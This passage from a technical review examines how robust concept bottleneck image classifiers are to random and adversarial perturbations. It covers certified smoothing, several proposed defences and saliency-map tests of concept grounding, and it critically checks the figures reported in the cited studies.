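*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier findings seem contradictory because researchers measured different kinds of robustness. It compares a CBM with an ordinary classifier under two kinds of change, both made inside an image generator.

The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code $z$, into a picture. Halfway through, an added encoder translates the generator's internal features into named concepts, and a decoder translates them back so that the generator can finish the picture. Each concept has a pair of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". The researchers can therefore alter an image in two places:

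- A geometric perturbation adds noise $\delta$ to the latent code, with $\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$. The picture changes gradually, and any of its features may change.
- A semantic perturbation picks $\tau$ concepts at random and swaps the two numbers of each. If "red belly" was present, the generator should now draw the bird without one.

Both classifiers, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a post-hoc CBM built on the same network, then receive the original and the altered picture. The researchers flip the generator's concepts and do not edit the CBM's own concept layer.

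The experiments used CUB with 15 frequent concepts and RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten everyday classes with 18 attributes. The tests used only generated pictures that the two classifiers assigned to the same class before any change, and this shared prediction served as the correct answer.

Three measures describe what happens when an image $x = G(z)$ becomes $\tilde x = G(\tilde z)$, where $G$ is the generator. The prediction flip rate is the share of altered images for which a classifier $h$ changes its predicted class:

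$$\mathrm{PFR} = \Pr\big[h(x) \ne h(\tilde x)\big].$$

The concept flip rate is the average number of generator concepts that change state, so despite its name it is a count:

$$\mathrm{CFR} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[C_i(c) \ne C_i(\tilde c)\big]\Big].$$

Here $C_i$ is a small classifier that reads concept $i$ from the generator's concept vector $c$. For semantic perturbations, the concept flip rate equals $\tau$ by construction. Decision function sensitivity is the average distance that the CBM's own concept vector $g(x)$ moves:

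$$\mathrm{DFS} = \mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|_2.$$

The results for CUB are averages over five random subsets of 200 images:

| Perturbation | Concept flip rate | PFR, ordinary | PFR, CBM | DFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 |
| $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.79 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 1.59 |
| $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 3.26 |
| $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 3.15 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 4.08 |
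| $\epsilon = 0.8$ | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 4.84 |
| $\tau = 1$ | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 |
| $\tau = 2$ | 2 | 58.4% | 60.9% | 2.57 |
| $\tau = 5$ | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 |
| $\tau = 10$ | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 |

The CBM changed its prediction 0.4 to 4.4 points more often at all nine budgets. The researchers tested each difference across the five subsets and applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests. Only the difference for five flipped concepts remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.032. The other eight corrected p-values were between 0.073 and 0.098.

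The CBM therefore likely has a small disadvantage on these images, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The subsets may share images, which would make their results more alike than those from five independent samples. Testing on new subsets also doesn't show how much the gap would vary if both models were retrained.

On RIVAL-10, the two models performed almost identically in this test. Even the largest latent shift changed only 0.02% of either model's predictions. With ten concepts flipped, 6.22% of the ordinary classifier's predictions changed, compared with 6.13% of the CBM's.

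The number of flipped concepts did not reliably predict how often the CBM changed its prediction. Latent shifts with $\epsilon = 0.5$ changed about three concepts and 87.8% of its predictions, while flipping five concepts directly changed 80.1%. Decision function sensitivity followed the prediction flip rate more closely, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that instability in the CBM's concept representation explains the flips. But the ordinary classifier, which has no concept representation, changed its predictions almost as often, so the sensitivity may mostly reflect how much the image changed.

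When the generator redraws a bird with five of its 15 concepts reversed, another species may be the better answer, so a changed prediction isn't necessarily a mistake. A classifier that kept its original prediction would count as robust here even if it had ignored the bird's new appearance.

### Random changes and deliberate attacks

Zhang and colleagues also searched for harmful changes with an improved version of projected gradient descent that adapts its own step size. The attack ran through the generator as well as the classifier, and changed either the latent code or the generator's concept vector. The table shows the accuracy that remained on CUB:

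| Attacked space | Budget | Ordinary | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Concept vector | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Concept vector | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The CBM withstood attacks on the latent code better, although random shifts of the latent code had changed its predictions slightly more often. These results are compatible because random noise tests typical directions, while an attack searches for the worst one. The CBM did 11.5 points worse under attacks on the concept vector at the smaller budget, but only 3 points worse at the larger one.

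Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck filters out geometric variation but also gives an attacker a new way to fool the model. The second claim goes too far, because the attack altered the generator's concepts and both classifiers received only the finished pictures. The result suggests that the CBM is more sensitive to changes in nameable features, but the experiment didn't test what an attacker could do with access to the CBM's own concept layer. Zhang and colleagues describe the attacks as a stress test, not a direct comparison of the models. The warning from Korshunova and colleagues applies here too, since a CBM with less useful gradients would also have done better against this attack.

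### Similar classes and longer concept lists

To find out why the two datasets behaved differently, Zhang and colleagues made RIVAL-10 harder by adding five or ten ImageNet classes at a time while keeping the same 18 concepts. A language model proposed the added classes, which were either similar or dissimilar to the original ten.

Similar classes made both models less stable. With ten dissimilar classes added, latent shifts of $\epsilon = 0.5$ changed 0.59% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 0.81% of the CBM's. With ten similar classes, the rates were 9.91% and 7.37%, so the CBM was more stable in this case. The researchers recommend concept bottlenecks particularly for tasks with similar classes, provided the concepts are well chosen.

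Their results with a second network, DenseNet-161, undermine this advice. With the same ten similar classes and the same $\epsilon$, the ordinary DenseNet changed 9.07% of its predictions and the CBM built on it changed 12.24%. When ten concepts flipped, these rates rose to 14.14% and 22.17%. The CBM's advantage on similar classes therefore seems to depend on the network. The ResNet-50 CBM was also less stable on CUB, whose 200 bird species include many similar classes.

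The experiments on vocabulary size kept the original ten classes and extended the list of 18 concepts to 27 and 36 with suggestions from a language model. These are the prediction flip rates when ten concepts flipped:

| Concepts | Ordinary | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

The CBM was slightly more stable with 27 concepts and less stable with 36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the CBM barely used some of the 27 concepts, while the list of 36 included correlated concepts that disturbed it. However, the gap with 27 concepts is only 0.13 points, and the standard deviations are almost one point.

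The ordinary classifier uses no concepts, yet its flip rate rose from 5.79% to 9.42% and then fell to 2.65%. The longer list must have changed the test images, because the generator also works with the listed concepts. Flipping ten concepts also reverses more than half of a list of 18 but little more than a quarter of a list of 36. The differences between rows are therefore weak evidence of how many concepts a robust CBM should have.

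Rasheed and colleagues had also found that adding concepts to the digits had an uneven effect. The joint CBM's accuracy under attack overtook the sequential model's at four added concepts, then rose and fell as they added more. Both studies give reason to doubt that a longer list of concepts is necessarily better.

### A guarantee through random noise

Randomised smoothing can prove that no harmful change exists within a certain distance, which an attack cannot do, but the proof applies only to a modified classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues use for latent shifts.

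Take any classifier and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its input many times. Each noisy copy yields a predicted class, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent one. Let $p_A$ be the probability of this class under the noise and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed prediction then stays the same for every shift of the input with an $L_2$ size below

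$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 in 90% of cases. With $\sigma = 0.10$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified radius is

$$R = 0.05 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.128.$$

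The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noise. Shifting the input by $\delta$ moves the centre of the cloud, but the new cloud still covers much of the old one, so the vote can't change arbitrarily. Cohen and colleagues showed that with two classes the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For this classifier, the winning class's probability falls to

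$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

In the example, a shift of 0.10 lowers it from 0.90 to 0.61, and a shift of 0.128 lowers it to 0.50, where the guarantee ends. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed if only $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known about the classifier.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier; the original classifier's prediction may change under much smaller perturbations. Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Zhang and colleagues estimated them from 1,000 noisy samples per image. They used a lower bound for $p_A$ and an upper bound for $p_B$, so that the guarantee holds with at least 95% confidence. If the bounds overlapped, the smoothed classifier abstained, which counted as an error.

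On CUB with $\sigma = 0.10$, the smoothed ordinary classifier was right on 81.7% of images, with an average radius of 0.103, compared with 77.2% and 0.092 for the smoothed CBM. The ordinary classifier also had the larger average radius at the three other noise levels. The CBM was more accurate only at the lowest noise level, $\sigma = 0.01, by 97.4% to 96.2%. Each average includes only the images that the smoothed classifier got right, so a radius should always appear next to the accuracy.

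On RIVAL-10, both models classified every image correctly and had a certified radius of 0.246 at $\sigma = 0.10$. That is close to the most the method can certify, because even a unanimous vote of 1,000 samples proves only that $p_A$ is at least about 0.99. The experiment can't show which model is more robust beyond that limit.

These radii are distances in the latent code, so they don't correspond to any number of brightness steps. They may not be comparable with the $\epsilon$ budgets of the earlier tests either. In a separate experiment, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 changed the ResNet's prediction 39% of the time, about as often as random shifts with $\epsilon = 0.1$. If the latent code has hundreds of coordinates, as is usual for this type of generator, the noise vector should be much longer than 0.1. So $\epsilon$ may have set the noise per coordinate instead of the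 length of the whole shift.

### A guarantee for flipped concepts

Concepts that are either present or absent need a different kind of noise. For each sample, Zhang and colleagues flipped each generator concept independently with probability $\rho$, generated the picture and recorded the predicted class. The most frequent class became the smoothed prediction.

Suppose an adversary flips a few concepts before the random flips. A random flip can undo the adversary's change or, on the untouched image, produce the same change by chance, so the randomized versions of the attacked and untouched images overlap. The certificate uses this overlap to calculate the lowest possible vote share for the winning class and the highest share any rival could reach. If the winner still leads in this worst case, the prediction is safe. The certified radius is the largest number of adversarial flips for which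 this holds, whichever concepts the adversary chooses.

With $\rho = 0.10$ and a single rival, the winning class needs more than about 94% of the votes to be safe against one flipped concept. On CUB, the average radius stayed below 0.01 concepts for both models at every $\rho$, so almost no prediction had a guarantee against even one flip. On RIVAL-10, with $\rho = 0.10$, the average radius was 1.83 concepts for the ordinary classifier and 1.82 for the CBM. The CBM had no meaningful advantage on either dataset.

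### How much of the dispute this resolves

Zhang and colleagues make a good case that whether a concept bottleneck makes class predictions more robust depends on the test. They compared one pair of models on one dataset, and the CBM did slightly worse than the other model under random changes, better under attacks on the latent code, and worse under attacks on the concept vector. Someone who ran only one of these tests could have drawn a general conclusion that another test would contradict.

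However, the study doesn't explain the result of Rasheed and colleagues, who attacked pixels, because Zhang and colleagues included no pixel-space test. The 2024 gains were also largest for sequential training, whereas a post-hoc CBM leaves its network fixed and so can't show how concept training affects the network's features.

The choice of images further limits the conclusions. Generated birds may differ from photographs in ways that affect the two classifiers differently. Using only images on which the classifiers agree ensures that both start from the same prediction, but it excludes images where the bottleneck had already changed the prediction, which may well be the ones closest to a class boundary. The classifiers may also agree on the wrong class.

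The original disagreement was also smaller than it appears, because a CBM can have fragile concepts and fairly stable class predictions. Sinha and colleagues showed that concepts can change while the class stays the same, and Rasheed and colleagues measured how often the class remains correct. It is still unclear whether concept training itself protects class predictions against pixel attacks, and the reversal after adversarial training in 2024 is a reason not to assume that it does.

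## Can training make concept predictions resist small perturbations?

Training a concept predictor on perturbed images makes its scores much harder to change, at least with the kind of perturbation used in training. On bird photographs, this training also lowers accuracy for both concepts and classes. Other defences clean up the input, correct the predicted concepts afterwards, or try only to keep the class prediction correct when the concepts are wrong.

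### Robust concept learning

In 2022, Sinha and colleagues published their attacks together with a defence called robust concept learning. They argue that attackers succeed because the training images cover each concept unevenly. CUB contains many birds with black wings, but not in every combination of size and shape, and an attacker can exploit the gaps. The defence fills these gaps with perturbed copies of the training images.

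The algorithm has two nested loops. The inner loop attacks the model's concepts during training. It uses projected gradient descent with step size $\eta$ to increase the concept loss of a training image $x$:

$$\tilde x \leftarrow \tilde x + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde x} L_C(\tilde x)\big), \qquad \|\tilde x - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

If the label is "black wing" and the model's score is 0.9, these steps push the score down. The outer loop then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

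$$L = \gamma L_Y(x) + \lambda L_C(x) + \alpha L_{\text{adv}}, \qquad L_{\text{adv}} = L_C(\tilde x).$$

The perturbed copy keeps its original concept labels, so the network learns to predict a black wing despite the perturbation. In the next round, the inner loop attacks the updated network, which keeps it from fitting only one set of noise patterns.

The researchers combined this with a hybrid schedule. During the first half of training, $\gamma$ is 0 and only the concept predictor trains. In the second half, $\gamma$ is 1 and the whole model trains at a lower learning rate. They hoped the first half would make concept predictions accurate and the second would do the same for class predictions.

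The paper's text defines $L_{\text{adv}}$ as the concept loss on the perturbed image, as above, but its pseudocode uses the class loss. Training on the class loss alone would not necessarily stabilise the concept predictions, because they can change on a perturbed image while the model still predicts the right class.

These are the results of the three attacks, with and without the defence:

| Attack and measure | Joint | Hybrid | Robust joint | Robust hybrid |
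|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, digits | 67% | 51% | 22% | 18% |
| Erasure, CUB | 66% | 59% | 32% | 23% |
| Erasure, X-rays | 62% | 54% | 5% | 1% |
| Introduction, digits | 114% | 102% | 18% | 13% |
| Introduction, CUB | 33% | 31% | 13% | 23% |
| Confounding, CUB: Jaccard similarity | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Confounding, X-rays: average change | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

Most of the improvement came from the perturbed images. The hybrid schedule alone lowered erasure on CUB by only seven points. The defence also remained effective at larger budgets. At a budget of 0.5, erasure on CUB reached 36% for the robust hybrid model, compared with 99% for the undefended joint model.

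The robust hybrid model did worse than the robust joint model against introduction attacks on CUB, at 23% versus 13%. A second set of results in the same paper gives the hybrid 7% at the same budget. The 7% may be a copying error, because it and its retention rate of 61% also appear together in the confounding results. The 23% is also doubtful, because the second set gives only 12% and 14% at larger budgets, where the attack should do more damage. So it's unclear which model resists introduction better.

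### What the defence costs

Sinha and colleagues say that robust and ordinary training give similar errors. That is roughly true for the digits, but not for CUB:

| Error | Joint | Sequential | Robust joint | Robust hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, class | 19% | 24% | 27% | 28% |
| CUB, concepts | 13% | 7% | 19% | 18% |
| X-rays, severity grade | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| X-rays, concepts | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

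A concept error of 19% means about 21 of the 112 concepts are wrong, more than the 15 that Opsahl and Antun considered about as good as guessing. The fall in erasure on CUB is less impressive than it looks, because a concept predictor that gave every image the same scores would resist all attacks. The X-ray results are more encouraging, since the concept predictions became slightly more accurate as well as more robust, and only the severity grading got worse.

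The tests may also overstate the protection. Sinha and colleagues ran the same gradient attacks on defended and undefended models, but reported no attack designed to get around the defence. Korshunova and colleagues had shown that a network can resist gradient attacks simply because its gradients are uninformative. This should be checked especially for the X-ray models, because confounding attacks changed the robust hybrid's concept predictions about 300 times less than the joint model's.

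The attacks stop when the predicted class changes, so an erasure attempt can fail either because the concept score barely moved or because the class changed first. The published success rates don't separate these two kinds of failure. An attack that allowed the class to change would have been a useful additional test.

### Unfamiliar perturbations

In mid-2025, Sinha and Zhang listed only the 2022 paper under adversarial robustness in their table of major studies. But by then Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks*, had tested whether adversarial training also works against perturbations not used in training. They trained eight concept models on one type of perturbation and attacked them with that type and another. Their main measure scores how well the predicted concepts satisfy a set of logical rules, with 100 as the best value.

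At the largest perturbation on CUB, adversarial training raised a plain CBM's score from 39.4 to 59.6 against the type of perturbation used in training, but only from 39.4 to 39.7 against an unfamiliar type. The other seven models showed the same pattern, with scores under unfamiliar perturbations changing by between −2.0 and +2.3 points, which is within the reported standard deviations. The protection therefore seems specific to the attack used in training.

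Li and colleagues propose correcting the concepts after the model has predicted them. Their method, AGAIN, uses rules about which concepts and classes go together or exclude each other. Each rule $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a value $\psi_i$, which is 1 if the prediction satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. The probability of a concept list $c$ for the predicted class $y$ is

$$P(c \mid y) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_i w_i \psi_i(c,y)\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(\sum_i w_i \psi_i(c',y)\big)},$$

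where the sum in the denominator runs over all possible concept lists. If this probability is too far below the highest attainable value, AGAIN assumes that someone has tampered with the image. It then switches concepts on or off so that the list satisfies more of the heavily weighted rules.

Under the largest unfamiliar perturbation on CUB, the method's concept accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 80.4% for the adversarially trained CBM. Its rule score was 92.1, but concept accuracy is the better test because a method that enforces such rules would be expected to score well on them.

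However, AGAIN leaves the concept predictor as sensitive as before. It also assumes that the attack hasn't changed the predicted class. If the class has changed, AGAIN's rules could make the concepts fit the wrong species. Even when the model correctly predicts a crow, a rule can restore "black wing" without any evidence from the wing. If all crows have the same class-level labels, the restored concept counts as correct even when the wing isn't visible, so the corrected list may describe crows in general instead of the bird in the photograph.

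### Cleaning the image first

Label-free CBMs have no human concept labels, so there is no reliable target for their concept scores on a perturbed image. Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, tried to remove the perturbation instead. They add noise to the network's representation of the image, then remove it with a diffusion model, a network that learns to reconstruct clean data from noisy data. Ideally, this also removes the adversarial perturbation. The model computes its concept scores from the result. Random noise had also improved class accuracy under attack in smoothing tests by Zhang and colleagues.

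The test attacked the model with ten steps of projected gradient descent and measured the relative change in the concept vector, $\|c'-c\|_2/\|c\|_2$. At a perturbation budget of 10/255, this change on skin lesions was 0.40 for an ordinary label-free CBM and 0.17 with the method. The improvement was smaller on blood cells (0.69 to 0.51) and retinal scans (0.41 to 0.36), and almost absent on lung scans (0.72 to 0.71).

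It is unclear from their description whether the attack's gradient passed through the denoiser. If it didn't, the attacker optimised the noise against a different model from the one tested, and a better attack might do more damage.

The class accuracy is also weak evidence for the concepts. The model classified 97.2% of attacked skin images correctly, compared with 88.7% for the label-free CBM. But its final layer receives the ordinary image features as well as the concept scores. Both the scores and the final layer are linear functions of their inputs, so the final layer could make the same predictions from the image features alone.

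Another possibility is to make CLIP itself more robust. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that slight pixel changes can easily mislead CLIP. The usual remedy is to fine-tune its image encoder on perturbed images from a classification dataset, but according to the paper, this weakens the encoder and the robustness transfers poorly to other tasks. The paper proposes fine-tuning that stays closer to CLIP's original training. This could help CBMs that make predictions with CLIP's image encoder, but it would help less with a label-free CBM that uses CLIP only to produce training targets and computes its scores with another network.

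### A wider margin in concept space

SPECTRA, Aditya Sridhar's defence in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, trains the label predictor to require a larger change in the concept vector before the predicted class changes.

For a linear label predictor with weights $w_k$ for class $k$, let $m_k$ again be the lead of the predicted class $y$ over a rival $k$. A change $d$ in the concept vector brings the two classes level when

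$$(w_k-w_y)\cdot d = m_k.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most $\|w_k-w_y\|_2\,\|d\|_2$. The change must therefore have a length of at least $m_k/\|w_k-w_y\|_2$. The shortest change points along the difference between the weights:

$$d^* = \frac{m_k}{\|w_k-w_y\|_2^2}\,(w_k-w_y).$$

The shortest such change over all rivals has the length $\rho$ used in the previous section.

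A small example has two concepts, "black wing" and "red belly", and two classes, crow and robin. Each class's total is a weighted sum of the concept scores, with no bias term. The weights are $(4,0)$ for crow and $(1,4)$ for robin. A bird with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 gets a total of 3.6 for crow and 1.7 for robin, so crow leads by 1.9. Subtracting the crow weights from the robin weights gives $(-3,4)$, which has length 5, so the bird is $1.9/5 = 0.38$ from the boundary between the classes. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is $(-0.228, 0.304)$. It moves the scores to $(0.672, 0.504)$, where both totals are 2.688, and any further step in this direction makes the model predict robin.

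SPECTRA adds a penalty to the usual concept and class losses:

$$L_S = -\log(1+\rho^2).$$

The penalty keeps falling as $\rho$ grows, so training can favor a useless label predictor if the penalty is weighted heavily enough. In the example, if the difference between the weights shrinks to $(-0.0003, 0.0004)$ and the crow has a bias of 2, the boundary is about 4,000 away, but the model predicts "crow" for every bird.

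### Why a margin of 4,200 is impossible

Sridhar tested different penalty weights $\lambda_S$ on 15 CUB species with all 312 attributes:

| $\lambda_S$ | Class accuracy | "Relative perturbation norm" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

No row of the table supports the abstract's claim that SPECTRA raised the norm from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2%. At a norm of 4,250, accuracy was 10.6 points below that of the undefended model. The small loss occurred at a norm of 14.3. Even that loss is hard to interpret, because accuracy rose by five points at $\lambda_S = 0.004$, which suggests that accuracy varies considerably between training runs.

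The larger norms also cannot be shortest distances. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so two vectors of 312 scores can be at most $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. If the label predictor predicts more than one class across this space, a change of at most 17.7 can change its prediction from any starting point. A distance of 4,250 would require a model that predicts the same species for every concept vector. With 15 species of similar frequency, such a model would be right about 7% of the time, not 61.6%.

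Even 14.3 is hard to believe. A change of this length would mean fully reversing about 204 of the 312 concepts. CUB's attributes fall into 28 groups. If each bird has about one attribute per group, two birds differ in at most 56 attributes, so their concept vectors are no more than 7.5 apart.

The word "relative" doesn't resolve the problem, because the paper never defines what the norm is relative to, and the values are the reciprocals of its attackability score, which averages $1/\rho$ over the images. The attack algorithm is another possible explanation. By default it returns a change that makes the target class beat all 14 others by the same tiny amount, rather than returning $d^*$. Forcing those 14 classes into a tie can take a much larger change than altering the prediction requires, and it can push scores far outside the range from 0 to 1.

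### Wide margins and fragile concepts

Even a real increase in the margin would not protect the concept predictions. SPECTRA computes its penalty from the annotated concepts and the label predictor's weights, so the penalty's gradient never reaches the concept predictor. Pixel noise could remove the "black wing" prediction as easily as before. A wider margin could even help an attacker who wants to change the concepts without changing the class, because the concepts can then change more before the class does.

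Sridhar argues that robustness in concept space carries over to pixels. If the concept predictor has a Lipschitz constant $\mathcal{K}$, meaning that the concept vector never changes by more than $\mathcal{K}$ times the change in the pixels, then

$$\|\delta_{\text{pixels}}\|_2 \ge \frac{\|\delta_{\text{concepts}}\|_2}{\mathcal{K}}.$$

This bound is correct, but the paper neither measures nor limits $\mathcal{K}$, which can be very large for a deep network. The paper also claims that a larger concept change always requires a larger pixel change, which is false. Suppose one concept score moves by 1 when its pixel moves by 1, and another score moves by 0.1 when its own pixel moves by 1. Changing the second score by 0.5 then takes a pixel change of 5, while changing the first by 1 takes a pixel change of only 1.

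The direct evidence from perturbing pixels is two example images. In both, adding noise to one body part changed the species predicted by the undefended model but not the species predicted by SPECTRA. Two images are too few to establish a success rate, and they show the effect on class predictions rather than concept predictions.

### Correcting a limited number of wrong concepts

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, also protect the class, but measure the margin in whole attributes. Each class has one or more valid combinations of attributes, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest number of attributes in which the combinations of two classes differ. Their model tolerates

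$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d_{\min}-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong attributes by counting every combination within this distance of a class towards that class. A no-entry sign, for example, is red and round and has a slash. If an attack turns "red" into "blue", the combination is still closest to the no-entry sign, and the model can keep the right class.

In one test, each image showed five handwritten digits and the class was their sum. When the researchers attacked one digit at a time with a budget of 0.11, the model's accuracy fell below 40% without this correction but stayed above 80% with it. The predicted attributes were still wrong, however. With large budgets, accuracy on the attacked attribute fell to almost zero, so a person reading the attributes would get a false explanation for a correct class.

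Chen and Zhao also built their datasets so that $d_{\min}$ was between 3 and 5. If two species differ in only one or two concepts, $r$ is zero and the method can't correct anything.

In their traffic-sign experiments, attacking the concept predictor on one attribute also lowered its accuracy on the others, which the researchers explain by correlations in the training data. All diamond-shaped signs in the dataset were white, for instance, so the model may have used shape to recognise colour. They then trained the predictor on images perturbed to attack one randomly chosen attribute at a time. After this training, attacks on one attribute reduced accuracy on the others much less, and the class predictions also became more robust.

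## Do maps of concept evidence point to the right part of the image?

On bird photographs, saliency maps of the evidence for a concept usually highlight the wrong part of the bird or the whole bird. Researchers use these maps because small-perturbation attacks can't show whether a concept score is spatially grounded. But a saliency map only estimates what the model used, so when it highlights the wrong area, the method that produced the map may also be at fault.

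### How Grad-CAM maps one concept

Convolutional image networks reduce a photograph to a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 cells. The last convolutional layer computes feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each cell. Grad-CAM, a popular map method, estimates how much each cell contributed to a score. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) defines Grad-CAM for class scores, but the method works the same way for a concept's logit $z_j$.

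Let $A^k_{uv}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(u,v)$, and let $n$ be the number of cells. Grad-CAM first computes how steeply the logit rises with each value, and averages these slopes over the grid:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial A^k_{uv}}.$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is positive if more of pattern $k$ raises the concept score. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

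$$M_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big).$$

Finally, it enlarges $M$ to the size of the photograph and lays it over the picture as a heat map.

Suppose the grid has only four cells, with the bird's head in one and its tail in another. The network has learned two patterns. "Hooked edges" has a value of 2 in the head cell, "dark feathers" has a value of 3 in the tail cell, and all other values are 0. To score "hooked beak", the concept predictor averages each feature map over the four cells, which gives 0.5 and 0.75. It then multiplies both averages by 2 and adds them, so the logit is 2.5 and the concept score is 0.92. Raising any single value by 1 raises the logit by 0.5, so both weights are 0.5. The map is therefore 1.0 at the head and 1.5 at the tail, which puts its peak at the tail even though the beak is on the head.

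In this example the two map values add up to the logit, so the map divides it exactly among the cells. This is true of any network that averages its feature maps and then applies one linear layer, apart from the bias and the negative values that Grad-CAM removes. If the later layers are more complicated, the map only approximates this division.

### The first maps of bird concepts

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) published the first such maps for CBMs. They trained joint and independent CBMs on CUB with the usual 112 class-level concepts and used three methods that assign a value to every pixel. The plain gradient is the slope of the concept score with respect to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages this slope over noisy copies of the photograph. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a path from a baseline image (here random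 noise) to the photograph, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.

For "wing pattern", the separate Integrated Gradients maps for solid, spotted and striped wings all covered the entire bird in both models. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. The maps for "bill shape" mostly highlighted areas other than the bill. Both models had predicted the concepts correctly on these training images, so ordinary prediction errors can't explain the result. The class loss can't explain it either, because independent training fits the concept predictor on concept labels alone.

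Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that none of the concepts corresponded to anything meaningful in the image. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a handful of example images, with no measure of how far off the maps were. They also suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuited to concept bottlenecks.

### How far the maps miss

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) trained four CBMs on CUB, each with a VGG-16 concept predictor. One was trained independently, one sequentially, and two jointly, one with a sigmoid between the stages and one without. Concept accuracy ranged from 94.9% to 96.9%.

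The main method for making the maps was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the concept's output value and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at every layer among the units that contributed to it. The total stays the same at each layer, and the share that reaches a pixel is that pixel's relevance.

In all four models, relevance was spread over most of the bird, with the eyes often standing out. Concepts with similar scores also had similar maps, even when they described different body parts. In one photograph of a wren, for example, the independent and sequential models scored both "brown crown" and "pointed wings" above 0.997, and the maps for the two concepts looked alike. Furby and colleagues inferred that the models probably used the same image features to predict different concepts.

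For the independent model, they then measured the distance between the most relevant pixel and the annotated position of the body part. With LRP, the average distance was around 100 pixels in images of 299 by 299 pixels. It was about the same with the plain gradient and about a third larger with Integrated Gradients.

Guessing the centre of every image might locate body parts as well as the map's most relevant pixel does. A randomly placed point is on average 114 pixels from the centre of an image of this size, and bird parts are probably closer than that because photographers tend to centre the bird. The most relevant pixel therefore gives little information about where the body part is. The maps could still locate a few concepts well, because this result is an average over many.

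### The concept trustworthiness score

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the comparison into a benchmark for several kinds of CBM. It covers only the CUB concepts that describe a body part, and works as follows:

1. Crop the photograph to the bird and resize it, so that small birds are not at a disadvantage.
2. Make a map for the concept with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that computes the weights differently, and enlarge it to the size of the image.
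3. Find the map's highest point and draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around it.
4. Count a hit if the annotated body part lies inside the box.

The concept trustworthiness score is the average hit rate. If $I_c$ is the set of images that contain concept $c$, $r_c(x)$ the box and $r_c^{\text{true}}(x)$ the annotated part, the score for $C$ concepts is

$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x\in I_c}\mathbf{1}\big[r_c^{\text{true}}(x)\subseteq r_c(x)\big].$$

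Each concept counts equally, however many images contain it. Huang and colleagues tested four existing types of CBM, including hard CBMs, which pass only zeros and ones to the label predictor. They built each type on eight networks: five convolutional ones (three ResNets and two DenseNets) and three vision transformers. These are the ranges, with scores out of 100:

| Model | Score, convolutional | Score, transformers | Class accuracy, all eight |
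|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 18.9–26.2 | 11.7–13.7 | 77.2–81.5% |
| Hard CBM | 20.6–28.1 | 10.4–15.8 | 76.9–82.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 28.1–32.3 | 12.0–18.4 | 77.6–81.2% |
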